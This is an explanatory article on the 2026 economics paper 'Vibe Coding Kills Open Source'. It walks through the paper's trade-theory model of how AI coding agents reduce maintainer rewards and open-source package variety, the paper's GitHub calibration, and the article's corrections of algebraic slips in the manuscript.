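# "Vibe Coding Kills Open Source": the 2026 economics paper, its model, its evidence and its reception

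## The paper, its authors and how open-source maintainers are rewarded

In *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (2026), the economists Miklós Koren, Gábor Békés, Julian Hinz and Aaron Lohmann study what happens to open-source software when people have AI agents use it for them instead of using it directly. Open-source software has a licence that lets anyone read, use, change and share its code, and commercial programs commonly contain some of it. The economists mainly argue that if the people who maintain this software gain from it only through direct contact with users, wider use of AI agents reduces the number of open-source projects and their average quality. They conclude that this would leave users worse off, even though the agents make programming more productive.

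### Packages, dependencies and npm

Developers mostly share open-source code as packages, which are reusable pieces of software that other programs install. A programmer who wants a calendar or a map on a web page will seldom write one, because somebody has already published a package for it. Anything a program needs to run is called a dependency. Packages have dependencies of their own, so an ordinary website can rely on a long chain of them, many of which its developer never chose directly.

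npm is the main public registry of packages for JavaScript, the primary programming language of web pages. A developer types one command, and the npm program fetches the package and everything it depends on. AI agents use the same command. Download counts therefore combine people's choices with agents' choices, which matters a good deal when the counts are used to measure popularity.

Each package needs a maintainer, who fixes bugs, reviews the changes that others propose and releases new versions. Some packages have a team or a company behind them, but many have one volunteer. Even good code needs continued work. Koren said on the podcast Practical AI that open source would decline if everybody stopped contributing today, because nobody would repair the bugs and security holes that keep turning up.

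Maintainers cannot easily charge for any of this. Next.js, a popular framework for building websites, carries the permissive MIT licence. In *The value of open source*, the developer Hayden Bleasel (2026) notes that the internet company Cloudflare could have copied Next.js and developed its own version whenever it wanted. If copies are free, maintainers' reward has to come from something other than selling them.

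### Two meanings of "vibe coding"

Andrej Karpathy, a computer scientist and co-founder of OpenAI, coined the term "vibe coding" in a social media post in February 2025. He described a way of programming in which one gives in to the vibes and can "forget that the code even exists" (quoted in NativeFirst's *Open Source Is Dying and Vibe Coding Is Holding the Pillow*). The programmer says what the program should do, runs the resulting code without reading it, and asks for changes if it doesn't work properly.

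People have since come to use the term more loosely. *Vibe Coding in Software Development* (2026), a review of academic and practitioner writing, reports that it usually describes a short loop in which a person states an intent, lets the model generate code, evaluates the result, refines the request, and repeats until the goal is met. That description doesn't specify how closely the person reads the code.

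Koren and colleagues define vibe coding differently from Karpathy. In their usage, an AI agent builds software by selecting and assembling open-source packages, often without the user reading the documentation, reporting bugs or otherwise dealing with the maintainers. Their definition turns on whether the user engages with the project, so a professional who checks every line the agent writes but never visits the website of any package it installed is vibe coding in their sense but not in Karpathy's. Koren granted on Practical AI that the phrase has a negative ring and said the authors kept it because it is the term people use. Readers who take "vibe coding" to mean careless amateur work will underestimate how much ordinary programming the argument is meant to cover.

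### What maintainers get out of it

Economists studied why programmers work unpaid long before AI agents existed. In *Some Simple Economics of Open Source*, Lerner and Tirole (2002) wrote that the behaviour of programmers and companies in open-source projects is "initially startling" to an economist, but that existing theory explains many of its features. They drew on theories of how firms and markets are organised, and on the theory of career concerns from labour economics, in which people put in effort now, for little or no pay, because others will infer their ability from the results and reward them for it later.

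Open source suits this motive unusually well because both the code and the record of who wrote it are public. A column on the writer Virginia Postrel's website, *open source software arouses researchers curiosity*, illustrates the idea with Linus Torvalds, who released the Linux operating system as a graduate student in Finland and later took a well-paid executive post at a Silicon Valley start-up. The column adds that the effect should matter most for people in remote places, who have few other ways to get an employer's attention.

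Lerner and Tirole conjectured that such an incentive is stronger when a programmer's performance is more visible to the audience that matters, when effort improves the performance more, and when the performance reveals more about talent. Yossi Spiegel later worked through the same three changes in a formal model, in *The Incentive To Participate In Open Source Projects*, and found that their effect depends on whether participation begins at a stable equilibrium, to which it returns after a small disturbance, or at an unstable one, from which it drifts away. It is therefore reasonable to expect more visibility to bring more contribution, but it won't necessarily do so.

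Between 1998 and 2002, Hann and colleagues followed contributors to three projects of the Apache Software Foundation, which oversees many open-source programs. Contributing more did not raise a programmer's wages, but programmers with a higher rank in Apache's merit-based hierarchy earned 13 to 27 percent more, depending on the rank, after controlling for work and programming experience. This fits the career-concerns story, in which programmers are rewarded for recognition rather than for the volume of their code. But the recognition came from fellow developers inside the project, so the study is weaker support for the idea the 2026 paper depends on, that a maintainer's reward rises with the number of people who use the package.

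Reputation is only one of the ways maintainers are rewarded. A user who gets stuck or needs a missing feature may hire the maintainer as a consultant, usually after visiting the documentation or asking a question on the project's page. Some maintainers sell extras alongside the free package. The makers of Tailwind CSS, a toolkit for styling web pages, advertise theirs on the same website as the documentation. Others sell a hosted version, which they run on their own servers so that customers don't have to. Bleasel counts hosting among the five places where the value of open source has come from, along with the trust that comes from being able to read the code, the freedom to fix it, the community, and its makers' knowledge.

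Maintainers can also receive sponsorship. GitHub, which hosts the code for a large share of open-source projects, lets users send money to maintainers through its Sponsors programme, and npm lets a package link to a funding page. Foundations give grants. Companies also pay employees to work on open-source projects the company needs, and these employees are in a very different position from volunteers who hope for donations.

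Many maintainers also like the work or like being useful. Bleasel describes people who publish code to make other developers' lives easier and expect nothing back. Koren said on Practical AI that the good feeling of solving someone else's problem is also an incentive, and that economics can account for it without converting it into money.

These channels depend on users to different degrees. Consulting and paid extras require people to visit the website, and small donations require them at least to know the package's name, but a salary or foundation grant can continue for years without any particular user reading anything. Koren's simplification is that whatever developers care about is roughly proportional to the human attention they receive, both for hobbyists and, to some extent, for corporate developers. That seems close to right for consulting leads. It is much less obvious for the people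 Bleasel describes who expect nothing back, since someone who never wanted an audience may not miss one. Koren would reply that even hobbyists are happier with a million users than with a dozen.

Koren had another reason for thinking that audience size matters more in open source than elsewhere. A company that sells proprietary software can do well with a few rich clients, but an open-source project keeps so little of the value it creates that it needs very many users. Citing work by Harvard Business School scholars, Koren said that open source creates value worth at least a thousand times the work that goes into it. Losing the attention of most users could therefore hurt a project badly, even if all of them still had the package installed.

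### Who wrote the paper, and which version is which

Koren says all four authors trained first in international trade. He is a professor of economics at Central European University in Vienna, and ANET Lab's profile *Miklós Koren* lists his main research fields as trade and economic development. Békés teaches at the same university. Hinz is professor of international economics at Bielefeld University and leads the trade policy research group at the Kiel Institute for the World Economy, according to Bocconi University's profile *Julian Hinz*. Lohmann had already worked with the other three on a study of where open-source developers find their collaborators. Koren reports that most of these collaborations are between people in the same city or within a couple of hours' drive, even though developers could in principle work together from anywhere. Békés, Hinz and colleagues found that distance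 matters less when developers belong to the same organisation.

The trade background is relevant because trade economists have standard tools for markets in which producers pay a fixed cost to enter, differ in quality, and sell to buyers who value variety, and in which a change in one part of the market must cause changes elsewhere. In Koren's version, a developer who builds a package and a user who downloads it take the place of two trading countries. The scarce resource is human attention, so people who give more of it to an AI agent have less for other things.

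Koren traces the paper to November or December 2025. The group had been studying the software industry for some time but had thought about AI mainly as users. Then Koren's social media feeds filled up with people showing off apps they had vibe coded and inviting others to download them. Koren wondered why anyone would, when they could make the same app, tailored to their exact needs, in half an hour with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Software now took so little work to write that it could be worth writing for just one person.

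That anecdote is about finished apps that nobody downloads, but the paper is mostly about the packages inside those apps, which agents keep downloading while people stop noticing them. The "final user" in the paper's model is often a programmer who builds a one-off program from existing packages, such as a script or an internal tool. Koren was proposing to do the same with that half hour.

The authors submitted the paper to arXiv, a server for research preprints, on 21 January 2026, though the manuscript is dated 23 January. In February the Centre for Economic Policy Research, a network of economists, issued it as Discussion Paper 21145 with the same abstract. Koren's publication list on EconPapers, last updated on 13 July 2026, still listed it as a working paper.

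The January manuscript contains the model, its theorems, the calibrated numbers and some descriptive facts, including those about Tailwind. Press coverage later also credited the paper with an experiment in which the researchers recorded which packages various AI models choose, but the manuscript does not include it. On Practical AI, Koren called the experiment a new part of the paper, still in progress, and described preliminary results from seven models. A press article quoted in the forum thread *who cleans up after the vibe coding party* gives the number as six. Claims about the experiment therefore rest on Koren's spoken account and on journalism.

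Some academics complained about the title, which Koren defended by saying "it's not click bait if it's true". Koren also admitted to being "a little bit alarmist" in choosing it, and the manuscript's closing describes the paper as a call to action, not a prophecy of doom. The abstract is much more careful than the title. Its claim applies "when OSS is monetized only through direct user engagement", a condition that excludes salaried developers and grant-funded projects.

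### The argument in brief

An AI agent makes existing packages easier to use. Because programmers build software largely out of other software, it also makes new packages easier to build, which should lead to more open source. But people who use a package through an agent no longer read its documentation, file bug reports or learn who maintains it. Each additional user therefore brings the maintainer less reward, which should lead to less open source. Both effects grow as more people work through agents. To determine which is larger, the authors first need to work out how many projects people start, and how many they share, when every user still deals with the software directly.

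## The model of open source before AI

In the baseline model, each user chooses a package, and developers decide whether to build a project and then whether to release it. Koren and colleagues adapted this structure from two well-known models of international trade.

### What the model takes from trade theory

Krugman (1980), in *Scale Economies, Product Differentiation, and the Pattern of Trade*, wanted to explain why industrial countries with similar resources trade so much with each other. In Krugman's model, consumers like variety and every product has a fixed cost. Anyone may start a firm, and new firms enter, each with its own product, until profits fall to zero. The number of products then equals the labour force times a constant that reflects the taste for variety, divided by the fixed cost. It therefore rises with the size of the market and falls as the fixed cost increases.

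Software fits this model well because nearly all of its cost is fixed. Writing a package takes the same work whether ten people download it or ten million. But Krugman's firms are all equally productive, which describes open source poorly, since one package may have a vast audience while another may have no users.

Melitz (2003), in *The Impact of Trade on Intra-Industry Reallocations and Aggregate Industry Productivity*, modeled firms that differ in productivity. A firm learns how productive it is only after paying an entry cost that it cannot recover. Staying in business costs a further fixed amount each period, so a firm whose productivity is too low leaves at once. In equilibrium, the least productive firm that stays makes zero profit, and a newcomer's expected profit equals the entry cost. Melitz pointed out that higher productivity can also be interpreted as higher quality at the same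 cost, and Koren and colleagues use that interpretation.

Unlike Melitz's model, the open-source version has no price-setting, because packages are free. It also has only one period, whereas Melitz's firms operate over many and face a constant risk of closing. Open-source projects in the model therefore never age or lose their maintainers. This means the baseline can't represent a package that thousands of programs still depend on but nobody maintains, which is one of the things people worry about most in open source.

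### How users choose

Packages differ in quality, q, and in how well they suit each user, which the model represents with a random number for every pair of user and package. Each user picks the one package with the highest product of quality, this random number and a productivity term, u, that is the same for every package. A user can therefore choose a mediocre package that suits them well.

The authors assume a distribution for the random number that makes a package's chance of being chosen by a user proportional to q^σ. The exponent σ (sigma) measures how readily users substitute one package for another. If σ is high, personal fit matters little and most users choose the best packages. At the paper's value of about 1.5, doubling a package's quality multiplies its users by 2^1.5, or about 2.8. If there were only two packages and one had twice the quality of the other, the better one would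 attract 74 percent of users.

To turn this into a share of all users, one divides by the total across the m_s packages that developers have released:

n(q) = q^σ / (m_s q̄^σ)

Here q̄ is average quality, with the average taken over q^σ. The shares add up to one, so a package can gain users only if other packages lose them.

Real programs combine many packages. Koren and colleagues simplify this assembly in their model, reasoning that someone who combines packages wants the same things as someone who picks one: high quality, ease of use and a wide choice.

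### Building and releasing a project

A developer pays a development cost Φ (phi) before knowing how good the project will be. The project's quality then comes from a Pareto distribution with a minimum of 1, in which the share of projects with quality above x is x^(−γ). With γ (gamma) equal to 3, one project in eight has more than twice the minimum quality, and one in a thousand has more than ten times. A lower γ would make outstanding projects more common.

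Releasing the project costs a further τ (tau) for packaging and sharing it. In return, the developer receives π for each user, whether in money, reputation or career benefits. The developer releases the project if these rewards add up to at least τ. Φ does not affect this decision because it has already been spent.

Better projects attract more users, so there is a cutoff quality, q₀, at which the reward just covers the sharing cost. Developers release every project above the cutoff and keep the rest private. Under the Pareto distribution, the average of q^σ above any cutoff is a fixed multiple of its value at the cutoff. This multiple, which the paper writes as Λ^σ, equals γ/(γ − σ). It is finite only if γ is larger than σ, which the authors assume throughout.

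The number of released packages follows in two steps. The average package has a share 1/m_s of the users, so the package at the cutoff has a share 1/(m_s Λ^σ). Its reward is π times that share, because the model scales the number of users to one. Setting the reward equal to τ and rearranging gives

m_s = π / (τΛ^σ)

Variety, as defined in the model, rises in proportion to the reward per user and falls in proportion to the sharing cost. It does not depend on m, the number of projects that developers build.

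The cutoff itself does depend on m. A fraction q₀^(−γ) of all projects clears it, so m_s also equals m q₀^(−γ). Solving for the cutoff gives

q₀ = (τmΛ^σ/π)^(1/γ)

When developers build more projects, competition for users raises the cutoff for release, so a smaller fraction of projects is worth releasing. Under a Pareto distribution, the increase in projects built and the decrease in the fraction released offset each other exactly, so the number released does not change.

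Free entry settles m. A project has a probability m_s/m of being good enough to release, and the average released project earns Λ^σ times τ, of which τ goes on sharing costs. People keep starting projects until the expected gain has fallen to the development cost:

Φ = σπ / ((γ − σ)mΛ^σ)

Substituting for Λ^σ gives m = (σ/γ)(π/Φ), which has the same form as Krugman's result. The number of projects is a constant times the size of the market, divided by the fixed cost.

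### A worked example

Take γ = 3 and σ = 1.5, so that Λ^σ = 2. Suppose there are 1,000 users, each worth $1 to the developer whose package they choose. Sharing a project costs $10 and building one costs $2. (These dollar figures are invented for illustration.)

The package at the cutoff must earn $10. The average released package earns twice that, or $20, and users bring $1,000 in all, so 50 packages are released. Their developers spend a total of $500 on sharing. The other $500 pays for development, which is enough for 250 projects at $2 each. This even split between sharing and development depends only on γ and σ, so changing the dollar figures would not alter it.

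Developers release 50 of the 250 projects. The other 200 earn nothing, and some of the released ones earn too little to recover the full $12 they cost. Only about 35 projects make a profit. The model assumes that people will accept these odds as long as projects pay off on average, which may be reasonable for those who enjoy programming.

If the cost of building a project falls from $2 to $1, developers build 500 projects instead of 250 but still release only 50. Those 50 are now the best tenth of the projects built rather than the best fifth, so their average quality rises by 26 percent.

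The formulas hold only if τ is at least as large as Φ. At these values of γ and σ, developers release a fraction Φ/τ of their projects, so if τ were smaller than Φ, they would release everything and there would be no cutoff. The paper's definition of equilibrium requires a cutoff of at least 1, but its proof that an equilibrium exists does not check this requirement. The condition implies that preparing a package for strangers takes at least as much effort as writing it. That may well be right for a library with good documentation, but it is harder to believe of a script that its author uploads unchanged.

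### The GitHub data behind the Pareto assumption

Koren and colleagues base the Pareto assumption on GitHub stars, which are public bookmarks that users give to projects they like. Of about 125 million repositories, or project folders, only 10.32 million (roughly one in twelve) have any stars. Among those, a few have enormous numbers of stars, and a Pareto distribution fits the counts well.

To measure the pattern, "Vibe Coding Kills Open Source" ranks repositories by stars and plots the logarithm of rank against the logarithm of the star count. A Pareto distribution gives a straight line on such a plot, and the steeper the line, the more quickly large counts become rare. The steepness, which is γ/σ in the model, is about 2. With σ = 1.5, a value taken from a study of video games, this implies γ = 3. A package then has one chance in four of attracting at least twice as many users as the package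 at the cutoff, and one in a hundred of attracting at least ten times as many. The top 1 percent of released packages would have 10 percent of all users.

The data support the shape of the distribution better than they support the model's explanation of it. In the model, a package has more users only because it is better or suits more people, not because it came first or already had many stars. Popularity that feeds on itself could also produce a heavy tail, and the plot can't show which cause produced this one. The repositories without stars are also a problem, because they are already public. They can represent the model's unreleased projects only if "releasing" a project means making it fit for other people to use.

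The result that the number of released packages is fixed depends on the Pareto distribution. If exceptional quality were rarer than that distribution implies, projects just above a high cutoff would have fewer rivals of much higher quality. Λ^σ would then fall as the cutoff rose, and building more projects would lead to more releases as well as better ones. A straight line on the plot is decent evidence against this, at least over the range of star counts where it stays straight.

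### How software lowers the cost of more software

So far Φ has been a given number. In the full model, it falls as the supply of existing packages improves. Koren and colleagues call this feedback the "software-begets-software" effect.

They measure the value of the available software as

U = q̄ · u · m_s^(1/σ)

U increases with average quality, with the ease of using a package, and with variety. It is also the expected benefit to a user, which is how the paper measures welfare. Developers appear in the model as users with a further purpose, so the same U determines what it costs them to build something new:

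Φ = κ^(1−β) · U^(−β)

Here κ (kappa) is the cost of labour and β (beta) is the share of existing software in making new software. The authors set β to one third, in line with estimates of how much software contributes to firms' output. If U doubled, the cost of a new project would fall by about 21 percent. However good the packages become, people still have to design the software and decide what it should do.

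If the reward per user rose by 10 percent and the development cost stayed the same, developers would build 10 percent more projects and release 10 percent more packages. But the extra variety makes the available software about 6.6 percent more valuable, which lowers the cost of building by 2.1 percent and draws in more developers. Their projects raise the average quality of what developers release, which lowers the cost a little further. The effects of later rounds shrink quickly. In the end, developers build 12.7 percent more projects. The elasticity of entry with respect to reward, which is the percentage change in projects for a 1 percent change in reward, is 1.25.

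A 10 percent rise in u, the ease of using packages, has a much smaller effect on entry. It lowers only the part of the development cost that depends on software, so the cost falls by about 3 percent. Feedback through quality brings the increase in projects to 3.6 percent, an elasticity of 0.375. Reward has a stronger effect because it changes all of developers' earnings and also how many packages they release.

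Each row of the table shows the effect of a 1 percent rise in one quantity, calculated from the paper's formulas with γ = 3, σ = 1.5 and β = 1/3.

| 1 percent rise in | Projects built | Packages released | Average quality | Benefit to users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward per user (π) | +1.25% | +1% | +0.08% | +0.75% |
| Ease of using packages (u) | +0.375% | 0 | +0.125% | +1.125% |
| Labour cost (κ) | −0.75% | 0 | −0.25% | −0.25% |
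| Sharing cost (τ) | −0.125% | −1% | +0.29% | −0.375% |

The feedback is fairly weak at these values. It increases the effect of easier-to-use packages on entry by only an eighth, from 0.333 to 0.375. A self-reinforcing boom would need a much larger β or a much lower γ.

### A mistake about the sharing cost

The last row of the table contradicts the January manuscript. Its text explains that a higher sharing cost reduces the number of released packages but raises their quality, and concludes that because γ exceeds σ, the quality effect dominates and "entry rises with τ". The formula printed just above that explanation gives the elasticity of entry as

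(β/γ − β/σ) / (1 − β/γ)

If γ is larger than σ, then β/γ is smaller than β/σ and the result is negative. Entry falls.

Going through the steps confirms the formula. If τ rises by 1 percent and the number of projects stays fixed, average quality rises by a third of a percent, but variety falls by 1 percent, and that fall lowers the value of the available software by two thirds of a percent. On balance the software is worth less to developers, so building costs more and fewer people start projects.

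The error may come from a related result that is correct. A developer who already has an excellent project earns more in gross terms when τ is high, because weaker rivals stay out. But someone deciding whether to start a project doesn't yet know how good it will be. For that person, the benefit of facing fewer rivals exactly offsets the higher cost of sharing and the lower chance of having something worth releasing. Given Λ^σ and π, the expected gain in the free-entry condition therefore doesn't contain τ. The sharing cost affects entry only by making new software more expensive to build.

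The authors also write that any change which raises entry raises average quality and user welfare. This claim fails for the same reason. A lower sharing cost raises entry and welfare but reduces average quality, because it lets weaker projects through. If τ fell by half, developers would start 9 percent more projects and release twice as many packages. Average quality would drop by 18 percent, but users would be 30 percent better off because they would have more packages to choose from.

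Neither slip affects the paper's main results about vibe coding, which hold τ constant. But the slips would mislead anyone using the model to judge tools that make publishing a package easier. Such tools discourage people from starting projects according to the manuscript's wording, but according to its algebra they encourage people slightly and benefit users a good deal.

### Does the market produce too little open source?

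Theorem 1 compares how many projects developers start and how many a planner would choose to maximise users' benefit minus development costs. According to the theorem, developers start too few projects whenever the reward per user is less than the value of a typical package to its user (π < q̄u). The authors regard this as the normal case, because reputation and donations give developers only part of what users gain.

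The paper's introduction, however, stresses business stealing, in which a new project takes users from existing ones. Business stealing ordinarily leads to too much entry rather than too little. Mankiw and Whinston showed in *Free entry and social inefficiency* (1986) that free entry leads to too many firms if firms sell identical products above cost and each newcomer causes the others to sell less. A newcomer profits from customers who switch from other firms, even though society doesn't gain from the switch. In one of their examples, seven firms enter a market where three would be best, and 26 enter where eight would be best.

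Product variety can instead lead to too few firms entering, because a new product that differs from existing ones benefits buyers by more than its maker can collect from them. Mankiw and Whinston found that either effect can be larger, depending on the form of demand. Dhingra and Morrow (2019), in *Monopolistic Competition and Optimum Product Diversity Under Firm Heterogeneity*, studied an economy like Melitz's, in which firms differ in productivity and compete for the same workers. They found that when the elasticity of substitution between products is constant, the two effects cancel exactly and no planner could improve on the market outcome.

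The shortage in Theorem 1 comes from the way developers earn their reward. It can't come from business stealing or differences in quality, because users in the open-source model have closely related preferences. A firm in Dhingra and Morrow's economy charges a price, so its revenue reflects what buyers are willing to pay, but a maintainer receives π per user however much time the package saves them. If π is small enough relative to the benefit, too few people will start projects, even though every user of a new package comes from an existing one, which is an extreme form of business stealing.

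The proof of the theorem compares π with q̄u and never subtracts the users whom a new project takes from others. With that loss included, 1 percent more projects raise users' benefit by a third of a percent and total development costs by 0.89 percent at the paper's parameter values. Development costs are half of all reward, so more projects are worth having if the benefit per user is more than about 1.33 times the reward per user. This condition differs slightly from the theorem's, but the difference hardly matters if users' benefit is about a thousand times the cost of development, the ratio Koren cited. The benefit is then about 500 times the reward, far above the threshold, and the theorem's direction still holds.

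The same formulas imply that the ideal number of projects is roughly 40,000 times the number that developers actually start. That ratio is not credible, and it shows how inaccurate formulas with constant elasticities can be far from the conditions they were calibrated for.

The planner in Theorem 1 chooses only how many projects to start and leaves each developer to decide on release. Variety then stays at π/(τΛ^σ) however many projects there are, so more entry would give users better packages but not more of them. The theorem therefore does not show that too few packages are released, although the manuscript also describes it that way.

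The distinction affects the two remedies the authors mention here, GitHub Sponsors to raise the reward per user and foundation grants to lower the cost of development. They say both would bring the market closer to the ideal. In the model, sponsorship increases the number of packages that developers release. A development grant raises only the quality of packages, unless it also helps pay for release.

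## How vibe coding changes the model's outcome

In the baseline model, every user works with packages directly and brings the developer the full reward. Koren and colleagues introduce AI by giving users a second decision. After picking a package, a user either works with it directly, reading its documentation and visiting its website, or leaves the work to an AI agent.

### Choosing between direct use and an agent

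The paper sets the productivity of direct use at 1 and calls the productivity of an agent ζ (zeta). If ζ is 1.3, agents are 30 percent more productive than direct use. Since people and tasks differ, the model multiplies each mode's productivity by its own random number, drawn separately for every user. Each user then chooses the mode with the higher result.

The random numbers follow a Fréchet distribution, and an exponent θ (theta) plays the role here that σ plays in the choice between packages. Direct use has a weight of 1 and the agent has a weight of ζ^θ, so the share of users who go through an agent is

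v = ζ^θ / (1 + ζ^θ)

If the two modes are equally productive, half of users choose each, whatever θ is. θ determines how many users switch when one mode improves. At θ = 3.5, the value used in the paper's adoption plot, an agent with ζ = 0.8 attracts about 31 percent of users and one with ζ = 1.3 attracts about 71 percent. At θ = 1.5, the same improvement would raise adoption only from 42 to 60 percent. A high θ therefore means that most users can switch within a few product releases, as soon as agents overtake direct use.

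A package's quality multiplies the benefit of both modes, so it cancels out of the formula for the vibe-coding share. That share is the same for famous and obscure packages, and the model can't represent agents that steer users towards particular packages.

### What the option of an agent is worth

In the baseline, u was a fixed number for how productive packages are. It now depends on how good the agents are. The paper scales the random numbers so that a single draw averages 1. The better of the two modes then has an average productivity of

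u = (1 + ζ^θ)^(1/θ)

The share of users who still go direct is 1 − v, which equals 1/(1 + ζ^θ). Substituting gives

u = (1 − v)^(−1/θ)

Trade economists use a formula of this form to value imports. They infer a country's gain from an elasticity and the share of its spending that goes to domestic goods, without needing to observe the quality of foreign goods.

If 70 percent of users go through agents and θ is 3, u is about 1.49, a 49 percent gain. Agents need to be only 33 percent more productive than direct use to attract that many users. The overall gain is larger because users can still go direct when an agent doesn't suit the task. For the same reason, agents that are worse than direct use on average still help somewhat, and with ζ = 0.8 and θ = 3.5, u is 1.11.

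A higher θ means a smaller gain for any given adoption share, because people who switch readily between two nearly identical options don't gain much by switching.

### The short run, when only developers use agents

"Vibe Coding Kills Open Source" first considers the case where developers build with AI agents but final users still use the software directly. The reward per user, π, stays the same, and only the cost of building changes.

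As in the baseline, the number of projects, m, is proportional to π/Φ, and the cost of building one, Φ, is proportional to U^(−β), where U, the value of the available software, combines average quality, variety and u. Variety doesn't change, because the formula for it, m_s = π/(τΛ^σ), does not contain u. Average quality is proportional to m^(1/γ), since a larger pool of projects raises the cutoff for release. Putting these together,

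m ∝ u^β · m^(β/γ)

Moving the m terms to one side gives m^(1−β/γ) ∝ u^β. The paper writes η (eta) for 1 − β/γ. If m₀ is the number of projects before AI, then

m/m₀ = u^(β/η) = (1 − v)^(−β/(θη))

This is the first part of Theorem 2. Average quality rises by the same ratio raised to the power 1/γ. Users' benefit rises by exactly as much, because users in this scenario gain only from better packages.

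With v = 0.7, θ = 3, σ = 1.5, γ = 3 and β = 1/3, η is 8/9, the exponent is −1/8, and 0.3^(−1/8) is 1.16, so developers build 16 percent more projects. Average quality rises by 5 percent, and variety stays the same. These figures and the other model results below are calculated from the paper's formulas, not measured.

Developers therefore release a smaller fraction of what they build. "Vibe Coding Kills Open Source" connects this with complaints about "AI slop", the AI-generated code that accumulates in public repositories without finding users.

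Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, offer a partial check. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub and matched each one who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. Adopting the full range of tools, from autocomplete to autonomous agents, raised the number of commits (recorded changes to code) by 180 percent, the number of projects developers worked on by 50 percent, and the number of releases by only 30 percent.

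Projects grew faster than releases, as Theorem 2 implies. But these quantities don't correspond exactly to the model's, because a release on GitHub can be a new version of an old package. The 30 percent increase doesn't refute the prediction that variety stays unchanged, because it is an effect on developers who adopted the tools, and they may have taken users from developers who didn't.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap between projects and releases to the human effort still needed to review and ship what AI writes. They find that AI output is a poor substitute for that effort, with an estimated elasticity of substitution of 0.25. (θ is a separate parameter, which concerns two ways of using a package.) In the open-source model, by contrast, developers hold projects back because competition for users has become tougher.

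The paper's data on app marketplaces fit the second explanation poorly. Since mid-2025 the number of new apps has grown sharply on the Apple App Store and the Chrome Web Store, and less on Google Play. Total use of new apps in their first three months has not grown on any of the marketplaces studied, and a rising share of new apps attract hardly any users. Developers in the model know how good a finished project is, so they would have kept such apps private. Either real developers often don't know how good their apps are, or publishing has become so easy that they no longer mind releasing weak ones.

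### The long run, when users switch too

Final users eventually adopt agents as well, and the authors then assume that

π = π̄(1 − v)

where π̄ is the reward per user before AI. They call this the traditional business model. A user who goes through an agent still uses the package but brings its developer nothing, so 70 percent adoption removes 70 percent of the reward.

Koren explained the reasoning to the Financial Times journalist Sam Learner in *After the vibe-code revolution, who’s going to pick up the garbage* (2026). A developer who wants to be popular among people, Koren said, will ask "why should I write something that is only used by machines?" Learner built a free tool that shows where rivers flow, which became widely viewed a few months before the interview for a job at the newspaper, and Learner credits it with leading to that job. An agent fetching the same river data for somebody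 else's app wouldn't have helped Learner get the job.

Two things now change at once, since π falls and u rises. Variety is proportional to π. Average quality is proportional to (m/π)^(1/γ). The value of the available software is therefore proportional to u · π^(1/σ) · (m/π)^(1/γ). Putting this into the free-entry condition gives

m ∝ π · u^β · π^(β/σ) · (m/π)^(β/γ)

and collecting terms gives

m^η ∝ u^β · π^(η + β/σ)

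The last step is to replace π with (1 − v) and u with (1 − v)^(−1/θ). Theorem 3 follows, with a subscript 0 again marking values before AI:

- Projects built: m/m₀ = (1 − v)^(1 + β(1/σ − 1/θ)/η)
- Packages released: m_s/m_s,₀ = 1 − v
- Average quality: q̄/q̄₀ = (1 − v)^(β(1/σ − 1/θ)/(γη))
- Benefit to users: U/U₀ = (1 − v)^((1/σ − 1/θ)(1 + β/(γη)))

At the same parameter values as before, the exponent for projects is 1.125 and 0.3^1.125 is 0.26, so developers build 74 percent fewer projects. The lower reward alone would have cut the number by 78 percent, and the greater usefulness of packages offsets only a small part of that.

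Developers release 70 percent fewer packages, and average quality falls by 5 percent. Users are 36 percent worse off. Being able to use agents raises their benefit by 49 percent, but having fewer packages to choose from multiplies it by 0.3^(1/1.5), or about 0.45, and the lower quality reduces it slightly further.

The table continues the invented example from the baseline, with its 1,000 users and its sharing cost of $10.

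| | Before AI | Short run | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward per user | $1.00 | $1.00 | $0.30 |
| Cost of building a project | $2.00 | $1.72 | $2.32 |
| Projects built | 250 | 291 | 65 |
| Packages released | 50 | 50 | 15 |
| Average quality (before AI = 100) | 100 | 105 | 95 |
| Benefit to users (before AI = 100) | 100 | 105 | 64 |

In the long run (second row), building a project costs 16 percent more than it did before AI, because developers have so few packages left to build on that the convenience of agents doesn't make up for the loss.

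No individual user can avoid this outcome by behaving differently. Someone who gave up agents would still have 15 packages to choose from and would lose the convenience. Each person who adopts an agent gains from it and has almost no effect on the number of packages, but when most people adopt one, they all end up worse off than before.

The model has one period, and its theorems compare settled states without describing the path between them, so "short run" and "long run" don't refer to any number of years. In practice, the code of the 35 packages that disappear from the table would stay online. The loss would consist of new packages that developers never release and old ones that they stop repairing.

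*The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026), a study of whether organisations have started to build software they used to buy, presents the finding of Koren and colleagues as a theoretical prediction. It concludes from this that researchers should measure whether people keep using and maintaining projects, as well as count new ones. The model supports that advice, because in the model the number of new projects rises in the short run even if it later falls by three quarters.

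### Does the bar for release rise or fall?

"Vibe Coding Kills Open Source" says in its introduction that vibe coding raises the minimum quality at which a project is worth releasing, but its Theorem 3 implies that vibe coding lowers this cutoff. Average quality is a fixed multiple of the cutoff, so it would fall by the same percentage.

The two statements apply at different times. In the example, developers have built 250 projects before AI and release the best 50, which puts the cutoff at 1.71 times the minimum quality. Suppose the reward per user drops to $0.30 before anybody has reconsidered whether to start a project. All users together then bring in $300, which supports only 15 releases, so the cutoff rises to 2.55. This is the effect described in the introduction, and a developer who has just finished a decent but unremarkable package might find it no longer worth releasing.

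It would also discourage people from starting new projects. After sharing costs, the 250 projects have $150 to divide, or 60 cents each, but each cost $2 to build. People start fewer projects until the expected gain matches the cost again, which weakens competition and brings the cutoff back down. If building still cost $2, 75 projects would remain and the cutoff would return to 1.71. Because the cost has risen to $2.32, only 65 remain and the cutoff settles at 1.63.

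### Why users lose only if θ exceeds σ

The model requires θ to be above 1, which is enough for the number of projects and the number of releases to fall. The results for quality and welfare also require θ to be greater than σ, because both depend on the sign of 1/σ − 1/θ. If θ equals σ, the gain from using agents exactly offsets the loss of variety, and users are as well off as before. If θ is smaller than σ, users gain, although the variety of packages shrinks just as much.

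The assumption means that using a package directly and using it through an agent are closer substitutes than two different packages are. Economists often assume something similar in nested logit models, where people first choose a group of options and then an option within it. In a well-known example, commuters choose between a train and a red bus. If the bus company adds an identical blue bus, it will take passengers from the red bus and not from the train, so the two buses belong in one group. In the open-source model, each package is a group, and the options within it are direct use and use through an agent.

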